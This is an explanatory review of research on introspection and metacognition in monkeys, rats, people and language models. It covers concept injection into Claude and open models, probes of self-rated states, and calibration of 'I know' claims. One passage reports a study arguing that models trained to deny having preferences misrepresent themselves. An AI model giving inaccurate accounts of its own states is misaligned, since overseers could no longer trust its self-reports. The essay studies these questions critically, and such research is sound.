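Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a less demanding criterion in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They say a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms, and that state or mechanism helps cause the description. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model writes a short sentence about elephants and then says whether its temperature is high or low. A high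 temperature tends to produce stranger sentences, so if the model judges correctly from the sentence, its temperature has helped cause an accurate report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. An experimenter could take a sleeping man's temperature and show him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then says he has a fever, the fever has caused an accurate report, but he found out the same way anyone else in the room could. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

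They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Comsa and Shanahan's task, and varied the kind of sentence they asked for. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second study, the models were no better at judging the temperature used to generate their own sentences than another model's, and no better than chance in either case.

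This shows how a model can seem to report on itself when it is only judging a text. But temperature is an unusual test case because it takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities. The sentence is the only trace of the temperature that reaches the network, so the models had no private way to detect it. Their failure is weak evidence about whether models can report states that a network does compute, such as how evenly matched two answers are.

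The two criteria would also classify animals differently. A chimpanzee that chose a token for "unsure" because it had noticed its hand wavering would meet Comsa and Shanahan's criterion but not Song and colleagues', because an observer could see the hand too. A monkey that used the weakness of its memory as a cue would arguably meet both.

The stricter criterion takes computation into account because an engineer can in principle read every number in a network, so without some limit a model could have no privileged access at all. But the limit may exclude too much. An outsider who wants to know how Llama would complete a sentence can give it the sentence, which takes no more computation than asking it to predict its own completion and is far more accurate. Taken literally, the criterion seems to exclude Binder's self-predictions, although Song and colleagues cite them as evidence of privileged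 self-access. The criterion might work better if the outsider could watch the model but not run it.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the two criteria as "thin" and "thick" definitions of introspection, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) builds on the thick one. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers still debate whether language models have privileged access. The paper's results don't settle this, and it suggests training a different model to predict the first one's responses, as Binder and colleagues did.

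### Saying "I know"

Some newer tests again rely on what models say, but check it more carefully. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) gave trivia questions to GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in late 2025. They asked each model in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer, so that it could not look back at what it had said.

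The percentages in this table follow from the rates that Park and colleagues report:

| Model | Claimed to know, when its answer was right | Claimed to know, when its answer was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

The last column measures how well the claims separate right answers from wrong ones. It is Φ⁻¹(first percentage) − Φ⁻¹(second percentage), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model whose claims were unrelated to its accuracy would score zero, and Park and colleagues regard 1 as moderate.

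Counting how often the claims were correct would have been misleading. Gemini's claims about whether it knew an answer were correct 91% of the time, the best of the three, but 93% would have been correct if it had always claimed to know. Its general tendency to say yes accounts for most of its apparent self-knowledge.

Smaller open models did much worse until Park and colleagues fine-tuned them. The researchers made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy on its answers and its claims to know, and moved the model towards the copies that scored best. After many rounds, Qwen2.5 3B improved from 0.29 to 1.02. Fine-tuned models also became better at recognising which invented facts they had learned. The models could hardly have done this by recognising which topics people generally know about, so the result counts against one of the simpler explanations. But the training may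 only have connected an existing signal to the word "yes", much as training connects a weak memory to a monkey's decline response.

Comparisons with people are still rough. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, none newer than GPT-5, and 36 people, and found that most of the models scored well below the people in metacognition. But one of the three parts of the metacognition score comes from a questionnaire that people use to rate their own metacognitive abilities, and a model's answers are especially vulnerable to the gaming problem. Scores are also hard to compare across studies because researchers use "metacognition" for everything from judging confidence to revising an answer (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognition in LLMs*).

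### A question that disturbs the state

Developers sometimes ask models to rate their own states with a number, for example in assessments of model welfare. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing a text. They used eight fairly small models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, and Qwen 2.5 7B. (The B stands for billions of parameters.)

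To measure "happiness", the researchers had each model answer neutral questions as if it were happy and then as if it were sad. They made a probe from the difference between the average activations, a formula that scores any later activation as closer to happy or to sad. They made similar probes for interest, focus and impulsiveness. Each model then had 100 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After each of the model's responses, the researchers asked it to rate itself from 0 to 9, and left this exchange out of the rest of the conversation.

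The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores during the response just before the question. Even where the link was reliable, those scores explained only 2% of the variation in ratings on average. Scores from the moment the model began answering the question explained nearly 14%. By then, the question had typically shifted the scores by about three standard deviations, compared with the same point after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous response shifted them just as much.

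So a model's rating is mostly unrelated to the state the researchers wanted to know about. Reporting an emotion can change it in people too, but in a language model, the question doesn't alter the activations already computed for earlier words, and the network can still use them. The model could therefore in principle report its state from before the question, but these models mostly didn't.

Martorell and Bianchi also pushed the activations along each probe's direction, which changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The probes therefore pick up something that influences the ratings. But a rating was more closely linked to its own probe than to the other three in only nine combinations, and the ratings changed little when the models were asked how the user seemed instead. Perhaps the models were partly rating the mood of the conversation.

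The main doubt about the method is what the probes measure. An independent model could tell which responses the researchers had pushed towards happiness, so the probes do track how happy a response sounds. The method also assumes that a rating ought to describe that same state. If that assumption is wrong, the mismatch may be partly due to the probes. Larger models might also do better, although neither the link with the earlier state nor the specificity of the ratings improved between 1 and 27 billion parameters.

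### Models that deny having states

A developer can also train a model to talk about itself in a particular way. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, looked for signs of this in 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 with each. In each conversation, the model said what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment and wrote a response to it. It then described what its thinking had been like and rated it on 16 scales, one of which ran from "automatic" to "intentional". A language model judged whether the model being tested had denied having preferences or experiences, and people checked some of the judgements.

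Denial was fairly uncommon overall, at 11% for the first question and 18% in the final survey, but rates varied widely between models. The Qwen 3.5 models denied having such states in 82% to 95% of conversations at both points. Kimi-K2.5, which, like Qwen 3.5, dates from early 2026, rose from 2.5% at the first question to 100% in the survey. GPT-5.1 rose from 5% to 85%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 50%. Meta's Llama models, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever denied having such states.

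Models from the same company tend to behave alike, and DeTure concludes from this that companies train their models to deny. This is plausible, but the study neither observed nor varied the training. With 40 conversations, a rate of 50% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The survey began with a summary of research on introspection in language models, which may have encouraged some models to describe experiences. DeTure also acknowledges that the labels may not distinguish a model that calls the question uncertain from one that says it has no preferences.

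The paper, which credits Claude as a co-author, also argues that the denials are misrepresentations. Models that said they had no preferences still chose prompts, often about thresholds, archives or silence. But a model has to produce something when a user asks for a prompt, and these themes may be common in the creative writing it learned from. Even if a model had a consistent preference, it might not be able to detect it. DeTure accepts that the benchmark measures whether a model's self-reports are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

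The differences between companies cast as much doubt on models' claims of rich experience as on their denials of it. If training can make a model answer "no" almost every time, it can presumably also make one answer "yes", and neither answer would have to depend on anything the model had detected in itself.

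## Recording and disrupting the brain during self-assessment

An animal's behaviour in opt-out tests does not show whether it judges its own memory, so researchers also look for evidence in its brain. They record from neurons while the animal decides whether to take a test, or temporarily disrupt part of its brain and see what changes. Other researchers now look for similar evidence in the internal states of language models.

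If disrupting an area of a monkey's brain leaves its memory for pictures intact but stops it from declining tests it would fail, its self-assessment must depend on a process that remembering doesn't need. If disruption always made memory and self-assessment worse together, a single process might be responsible for both. Behaviour alone can't separate these possibilities, because memory and self-assessment normally improve and worsen together in a healthy animal.

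A disruption would be stronger evidence of self-assessment if it made the animal's choices to decline match its errors less well. A change in how often the animal declines isn't enough, because a drug could change its willingness to answer without damaging any process of self-assessment. For example, the simple subject in the dot task declined 34% of hard patterns. If a drug made declining more attractive and doubled the width of the band in which the subject declined, the subject would decline 62% of them and would be just as accurate as before when forced to answer.

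### One signal for the choice and the certainty

The best-known recordings support a single process. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009), two monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some of which moved together to one side while the rest moved at random. After a delay, the monkeys looked at one of two targets to indicate the direction. On half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, and looking at it earned a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys chose this target more often when the motion was weak or brief. They were also more accurate when they turned it down than when it was not available, even when the dots were identical.

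Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. A neuron fired faster when the monkey was going to choose the target in the neuron's part of the visual field, and more slowly when it was going to choose the opposite target. On trials when the monkey later took the certain reward, the neuron fired at an intermediate rate before the third target appeared, when the monkey could not know whether there would be one.

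The firing rates varied less from trial to trial than they would have if the intermediate average came from a mixture of high and low rates. Across trials with identical dots, fluctuations in firing also helped predict whether the monkey would take the certain reward, so the link between firing and choice did not arise only because both depended on how difficult the stimulus was.

The firing rate in LIP seems to play the same role as the percept in the simple subject. Kiani and Shadlen's model adds the time taken to reach a decision. Slow decisions tend to come from weak motion, so evidence and time together give a better estimate of the chance of being right than evidence alone. The model doesn't need a second process to inspect the one that makes the decision.

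Later studies of monkeys suggest the same. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that shortly before a monkey makes a choice, its LIP neurons carry information about whether the choice will be correct. In *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, monkeys indicated direction and confidence with a single eye movement. A model in which choice and confidence developed together fitted their behaviour well, but a model in which confidence depended on evidence processed after the choice did not. This counts against the post-decisional model for that task, though having to report both at once may encourage animals to work them out together.

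*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* describes an experiment that used light to suppress neurons in an area that supplies evidence about motion. The monkeys' choices and confidence shifted together for a while. This would happen if a single process produced both choice and confidence, but also if two processes both received evidence from that area.

*Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues, 2008) reports signals of confidence in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a region behind the eyes that is also involved in expecting rewards. The rats sorted odours into two categories, and the experimenters made some odours harder to classify by bringing them closer to the boundary between the categories. Many neurons fired as models of confidence predicted. The rats also waited longer for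 a delayed reward when the models implied they should be more confident.

Learned links between odours and rewards did not readily explain the firing. But Kepecs and colleagues conclude that a brain can compute confidence by "relatively simple operations" on the evidence behind a choice, which supports a first-order explanation. They also suggest that confidence may be a basic part of decision-making.

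These studies also differ in what the neurons seem to represent. *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence* contrasts LIP, where choice and confidence are closely linked, with other areas in rats and monkeys, where signals represent confidence regardless of which answer the animal chose. The two findings are compatible. The LIP researchers thought the parietal cortex probably passes its estimate of certainty to areas that anticipate reward, according to a University of Washington news release.

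### Changing the judgement but not the skill

Neuroscience News' *Gambling with Confidence* describes a later experiment in which Kepecs, Armin Lak and others disrupted the rats' orbitofrontal cortex. The rats made decisions as accurately as before, but the time they were willing to wait reflected their confidence less well. The disruption may have impaired their ability to turn the quality of the evidence into an expectation of food, which they could do without representing their own uncertainty.

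In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization* (2013), Yutaka Komura and his colleagues reported a similar separation in monkeys. The pulvinar is a deep brain structure closely connected with the visual cortex. Most of its responses did not correlate with what the monkeys saw, but they were weaker when the monkeys opted out. When the experimenters silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys opted out more often but categorised the stimuli as well as before.

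A wider band could also produce this kind of result. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* suggests a rival explanation. Silencing part of the pulvinar made animals less inclined to choose stimuli on the opposite side of space but hardly changed their ability to tell stimuli apart. Komura's monkeys may likewise have become less willing to select an answer. The weaker responses before opting out fit a confidence-based account, but they could also accompany a weak inclination to answer.

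Studies of the frontal cortex give better evidence for a separate process. Subias and colleagues describe several in which monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, still remembered or perceived things but judged their own performance poorly. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex in people similarly makes their judgements about their performance less accurate without impairing the performance itself.

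In 2017 Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues had macaques decide whether they had seen a picture before and then bet on their answer. Silencing one frontal area made the bets less accurate for pictures seen longer ago, and silencing another made them less accurate for recent ones, but neither impaired recognition. In 2018 they found that silencing the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, made the monkeys' bets less accurate for pictures they had not seen. The monkeys could still recognise pictures and bet sensibly on the ones they had seen.

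These selective effects are hard to explain as a change in the monkeys' general willingness to bet. If a monkey had forgotten what the betting options meant, or stopped caring about the larger reward, it should have bet badly on all the pictures. The results suggest that some brain processes use information about memory but are not needed for remembering. They don't show whether those processes represent a memory as a memory, or only connect different memory signals to a bet.

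### A choice between one's own accuracy and fixed odds

In all these experiments, the animal judged its chances after seeing the stimulus, and usually after deciding what it was. People can also judge how well they will do at a task before attempting it. Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, tested this ability in four macaques and compared them with 23 people.

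At the start of each trial, the monkey saw two clouds of moving dots and chose one by reaching towards it. It then had to judge whether the dots in that cloud were moving left or right. The clouds offered different kinds of risk:

- The white cloud always had 100 dots, and a right answer always earned juice. Between 3% and 75% of its dots moved together, a proportion called the coherence. The chance of juice therefore depended on how accurately the monkey could judge the motion.
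- The blue cloud was easy to judge because all of its dots moved together. It had between 10 and 90 dots, and their number gave the odds of juice for a right answer, from 10% to 90%.

If a monkey would be right about a particular white cloud 80% of the time, it should prefer that cloud to a blue one with 60 dots, but not to one with 90.

Both clouds moved downwards while the monkey was choosing. The chosen cloud then moved to the middle of the screen, and its motion turned 90 degrees, unpredictably to the left or right. While choosing, the monkey could therefore see how clear the motion was but couldn't work out the answer. This rules out response competition between "left" and "right", since neither was yet a possible answer.

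The monkeys chose the white cloud more often when their expected accuracy, meaning their average accuracy at that coherence, was higher or when the blue cloud's odds were lower. One of the four monkeys showed the first effect only when Miyamoto and colleagues limited the analysis to the four easiest of the seven levels of coherence, from 25% upwards. They did this after finding that the monkey did not show the effect across all seven levels, which somewhat weakens that monkey's result.

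They suggest that the monkeys could not accurately predict their performance on the hardest clouds. That may be right, but very weak motion also looks much the same at 3% as at 6%, so a monkey that judged only by how clear the motion looked would have trouble with the same clouds.

The monkeys also gave more weight to the blue cloud's odds than to their own expected accuracy. People gave the two about equal weight, and the difference between the species was statistically significant (p = 0.023).

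### Areas 45a and 47/12o

Three of the monkeys did the task in a brain scanner. While they chose a cloud, activity in area 45a, on the lower side of the frontal lobe, rose with their expected accuracy on the white cloud. This happened whether or not they chose the white cloud, but the activity peaked sooner when they did. Activity in the nearby area 47/12o rose with the blue cloud's odds instead, and its peak was higher when they chose the blue cloud. When the monkeys then judged the motion, expected accuracy was related to activity in other areas, including LIP, but not in 45a.

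Miyamoto and colleagues then used focused ultrasound to temporarily disrupt each area in three monkeys, applying it to both sides of the brain before the task. For comparison, they aimed it at a parietal area that the task doesn't involve, or went through the same procedure without switching the ultrasound on. They ran 80 sessions in all.

After disruption of area 45a, higher expected accuracy no longer made the monkeys more likely to choose the white cloud. After disruption of 47/12o, the blue cloud's odds affected their choices less. Both effects differed greatly between the two areas, even though the areas are only about 12.5 millimetres apart. Neither disruption changed how accurately the monkeys judged the motion of the cloud they had chosen.

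So the monkeys lost some of their ability to choose between tasks, but could still do them. A general loss of motivation can't easily explain why disrupting the two areas had different effects. The disruption reversed the influence of the monkeys' estimated accuracy on their choices, and they tended to avoid the easier white clouds. If it had only removed the estimate, that influence should have disappeared. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that without a reliable estimate, the monkeys became averse to the white cloud. That would explain a general dislike of white clouds better than a particular dislike of easy ones, although the researchers note that the monkeys were already ambivalent about the hard ones.

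The evidence for area 47/12o is also weaker in a simpler task, in which the monkeys chose between two blue clouds. Disrupting 47/12o made their choices worse than in the comparison sessions, but not significantly worse than disrupting 45a did.

### The comparison with the human brain

In people, a single region, the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, responds to both expected accuracy and fixed odds. Its activity rises more steeply when people choose the task that depends on their own accuracy. In an earlier experiment with eight people, magnetic stimulation of this region impaired their choice between tasks but not their performance on them. The effect was about as large as the effect of disrupting area 45a in monkeys on trials with strong motion.

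No single area in the macaque brain closely matches this human region. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore compared connectivity, meaning how closely activity in one area rises and falls with activity in others. Neither 45a nor 47/12o was a good match alone. They then combined the two by taking the stronger connection to each of eight other areas involved in the task. The combined pattern resembled that of the human region more closely than 97.8% of randomly shuffled patterns did. They also searched the whole human brain for the best match and found it in the same region.

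They propose that part of an ancestral area expanded in the human line and acquired connections that, in macaques, belong mainly to 45a. This is plausible, but combining two macaque areas also makes a match easier to find. Differences also appeared when they examined areas unrelated to the task. The human region is strongly connected to the frontopolar cortex, unlike the two macaque areas. This connection may help explain why people gave more weight to their own expected accuracy.

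A shared origin would suggest that monkeys and people use related processes to choose between tasks, but it would not show that monkeys represent their accuracy as their own. People seem to use a similar mechanism to predict how well someone else will do, as long as that person is no more skilled than they are.

### Could the monkeys have learned what each cloud pays?

The monkeys could see how coherent the motion was. The three in the scanner each made 1,800 correct decisions there, in addition to their training, so they had many chances to learn that clearer motion brings more juice.

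Miyamoto and colleagues tried to rule out that the monkeys had only learned what reward to expect at each level of coherence. They compared trials with the same coherence. A monkey that chooses the white cloud although the blue one offers good odds should be especially confident. If the blue cloud offers poor odds, the monkey may choose the white one only because the alternative is worse. All four monkeys judged the motion more accurately, on average, after turning down good odds than after turning down poor ones. If they had only learned the expected rewards, they should have been equally accurate in both cases. Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were assessing their own likely performance on each trial.

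But the monkeys could have learned only how often clouds that look a certain way bring juice. Suppose a monkey is alert on half the trials at a given coherence and gets 80% of them right, and is drowsy on the other half and gets 60% right. Motion looks clearer to it when it is alert, so it values the white cloud at 80% when alert and 60% when drowsy. When the blue cloud offers 70%, it takes the white one only when alert and is right 80% of the time. When the blue cloud offers 30%, it always takes the white one and is right 70% of the time. The monkey therefore passes the test by ten percentage points.

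This is the accuracy advantage again, and as in opt-out tests, it doesn't show that the monkey used information about itself. The good odds might also have excited the monkeys and made them try harder. Miyamoto and colleagues found that monkeys did not improve more in sessions when they took the white cloud against the odds more often, but this comparison would not detect effort that changed from trial to trial. They could test for such effort by sometimes showing both clouds and then assigning the white one.

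The signal in brain area 45a followed the monkeys' average accuracy at each coherence more closely than it followed coherence itself, so it was probably not just a response to the motion. But every right answer about a white cloud earned juice, so average accuracy matched average reward. A learned link between coherence and reward would produce the same signal.

The signal was not a general expectation of reward either, because it did not respond to the blue cloud's odds. However, the monkey had to use motion to value one cloud and the number of dots to value the other, and different brain areas might store what it had learned about each. To test this, experimenters could make a cloud's coherence stand for fixed odds while keeping the cloud easy to judge, for instance by giving the monkey a separate cue to the answer. If 45a tracked those odds too, its signal would probably reflect the reward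 linked to coherence rather than the monkey's own accuracy.

### What reward training can build

Most of these experiments face a broader objection. The animals trained for a long time on tasks that rewarded them for opting out or betting at the right moments, and they may have solved these tasks by learning links between what they saw and what to do. If so, the activity of the neurons that carried those links would still change when an observer would call the animal confident. Finding such neurons shows where the brain might compute the signal, but doesn't make this explanation any less likely.

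In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, researchers used rewards to train an artificial neural network on a visual task with an option to decline. The network came to represent its decision and its confidence with a single variable, and individual units behaved much like the neurons that Kiani and Shadlen recorded. The rewards were enough to produce this pattern without a separate part of the network to monitor the decision.

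Experiments that disrupt the brain are less vulnerable to this objection, because they show that an area affects self-assessment. But the area might only store a learned link between a weak memory and a low bet, in which case silencing it would spoil the bets and leave the memory intact. An experimenter could make this explanation less likely by training a monkey to bet in one task, then disrupting the area when the monkey first bets in a very different one. If the monkey bet poorly only during the disruption, the area would be doing more than storing links to the original stimuli. It could still be applying a general rule, such as betting low whenever a memory is weak.

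## Changing a machine's internal state and asking what it notices

Experimenters can silence part of a monkey's brain, but they can't insert a chosen thought and then ask the monkey about it. They can come close with a language model, because they can read and change every number in the network. For example, they can add the pattern that stands for "bread" while the model reads an unrelated question. They can then compare what the model reports with what they added, which the text does not reveal.

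Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, calls this method concept injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he used it on nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1.

### How to inject a concept

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He did the same for many other words and subtracted the average of their activations from those for "bread". This removes whatever the prompts have in common and leaves a pattern mostly specific to bread.

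The injection itself is an addition. If h is the list of activations for a token and v is the pattern, the network carries on from

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. In Opus 4.1, strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the pattern from just before this question until the end of the model's reply.

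An injected pattern for bread also makes the model more likely to write about bread. If it wrote two sentences about loaves and then reported a thought about bread, it could have inferred the thought from its own text, as any reader could. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought *before* mentioning the concept. In one trial that failed this test, the model denied detecting anything, compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd.

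In tests with 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and the other models succeeded less often. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect one, so a "yes" from these models was evidence that an injection had occurred.

In many of the failures, the model answered no. Sometimes the concept affected the answer anyway. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections made it write about the concept as if it were real, or produce garbled text.

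Lindsey tested whether the injections just made the model more inclined to answer yes by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. It did not answer yes more often. A bias towards yes may still explain results in other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ely Hahami and colleagues traced success on yes-or-no versions of the task partly to a general shift towards answering yes. The shift did not explain success on a harder version with ten sentences.

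### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its own state meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to, and then the description is accurate but not grounded.
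- Internality: the influence runs through the network's activations, not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact about its own state before or while describing it, and does not merely translate the state into words.

He uses an imagined case to explain why metacognitive representation is needed. An experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates neurons that make it likely to write "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and the stimulation supplies the next word. The resulting sentence is true, and the stimulation caused it by a route inside the model. But the model need not have represented that it was thinking about love.

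Asking a yes-or-no question is meant to exclude this. Pushing the network towards the word "bread" does not push it towards "yes", so it needs a further step to answer "yes". Lindsey infers that the network must in some way have represented the presence of an unusual thought. He calls this evidence indirect and says he has not directly demonstrated a metacognitive representation.

The inference seems too quick. There has to be a further step, but that step needn't represent a thought. For example, a car turns low fuel into a warning light without having any thought about its fuel.

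### A word the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself. For example, he might write "bread" after an unrelated sentence. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that, without asking it to look for injected thoughts. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident.

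Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word "bread" as its own when he injected the pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, while the model was reading the sentence. Injecting the pattern for some other word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect. The model also made up reasons why the word had come to mind, much as people did in the choice-blindness experiment.

The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the model was not judging from the text alone. It apparently used activations from before the reply to decide whether the reply was its own. This result is a good example of both grounding and internality. But a network is always predicting the next words, and it could produce the same result with a simple check of "bread" against its earlier predictions, without representing those predictions as intentions. Lindsey suggests a check of roughly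 this kind. The effect was strongest at a layer just past the middle of the network, where injection had not worked well in the detection task, so he thinks the two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

He also tested whether models could control their activations. He told them, for instance, to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence. Their activations resembled the aquarium pattern more than when he told them not to think about aquariums. He accepts that this may not require introspection, since the network could be giving more weight to a word that the instructions made important.

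### Altered or only unusual?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that experiments of this kind don't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, a report must depend on privileged access and come from a second-order computation, one that represents something about another representation in the network.

Singh and colleagues first examine experiments in which models seem to lack even privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown models sentences with labels calculated from the models' own activations, and the models learned to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the network has processed them together, and it did at least as well as the models. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always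 choosing the most common label. The models could therefore have succeeded by classifying the sentences.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text doesn't reveal the injection. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model always works from its own activations. It uses them even to judge the sentiment of a text, and nobody calls that introspection. The researchers imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' overall size exceeds a threshold. This rule might detect injections reliably, and its reports would be the same as those of a system that really monitored itself.

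They also identify a problem with the experiment's design. If every trial is either normal or injected, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but put misleading sentences such as "You are obsessed with X" before the question, with a concept in place of X.

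Several open models reported injections when they were given misleading prompts instead. When Gemma 3 27B could only say whether or not there had been an injection, it reported one on 11% of injected trials, 49% of trials with a misleading prompt, and none of the normal trials.

The researchers then let the models choose among three answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers to one version of the question:

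| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added a misleading prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a misleading prompt, mostly because injections made it more likely to report any interference. When it did report interference, it attributed it to an injection 52% of the time after injections and 38% of the time after misleading prompts, so its reports carried only a little information about the kind of interference. With a different wording, it chose "injected thought" disproportionately often and did no better than chance overall.

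This supports the view that the models were responding to something unusual, but the test has weaknesses as evidence about Claude. Singh and colleagues could not run it on the Claude models, and they injected patterns at the layer where each open model did best, which for Llama was close to the input. A pattern added there may resemble the effect of words in the prompt more than one added two-thirds of the way through the model. The misleading prompt is also strange text to put just before a question about planted thoughts, and it might itself cue a model to report an injection.

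Being able to tell where a thought came from is different from being able to represent it. A person may know that she keeps thinking about bread without knowing why. Singh and colleagues agree, and add that a model could pass their test by learning the typical signature of each kind of interference, without any second-order representation. They conclude only that success in the original task is not enough to show introspection.

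### Noticing something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, separates detecting an injected concept from identifying it. They found that large open models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept, and their wrong guesses came earlier than their right ones.

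Lindsey had seen signs of this in Claude. When he injected the reverse of a concept's pattern at a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 detected it about as well as the original pattern, but he could find no regularity in the words it named. He suspected that it was making them up.

A model could notice a thought without knowing what it was about, and the memory flag that Hampton proposes for the monkey would work in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such a mechanism also fits leading theories of human introspection. Their result makes the model's "yes" more interesting than the word that follows, because an injected pattern for bread would make the word "bread" likely even if the model had noticed nothing. But a simple anomaly detector would also provide a general signal that something is wrong.

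The models' reports may have some content, though. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how much information its answers gave about which concept had been injected. Perfect identification would have given about 3.2 bits. The model's answers gave 0.61 bits with an ordinary prompt and 1.05 bits after it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

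### A default answer of "no"

The document also raised the rate at which the Qwen model reported injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6%. With an ordinary prompt, the model nearly always denied an injection. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at intermediate layers into predicted words, they found clear signs that the model had detected the injection, even though its answers denied it. These signs faded in the last few layers.

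*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, suggests how this could happen. The researchers studied Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts and broke its computation down into features, which are simpler patterns that respond to particular kinds of input. Some features, called gates, push the model towards answering no by default. Others, called evidence carriers, respond to injected patterns in earlier layers and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates.

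A bias towards "yes" does not fully explain these results. If the model detected concepts only because their patterns pointed in a "yes" direction, swapping that part of the pattern between detected and undetected concepts should have reversed the results. Instead, the swap lowered the detection rate from 66% to 39% for the previously detected concepts and raised it from 9% to 34% for the others. Swapping the rest of the pattern had effects of a similar size.

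Macar and colleagues also subtracted one concept's pattern from another's and injected both the difference and its negative. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two injections could succeed. Both succeeded for 23% of pairs made from concepts that the model usually detected.

The ability to tell injected trials from normal ones appeared only after the models' later training. The original Gemma model, trained only to predict text, produced reports of an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. Another model, OLMo, has public checkpoints from each stage of training. The ability did not appear after training on examples of good replies, but emerged when the developers trained the model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. No particular topic in the training data was necessary. Nobody had trained the model to detect injections,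 so it presumably adapted a process it had learned for another purpose.

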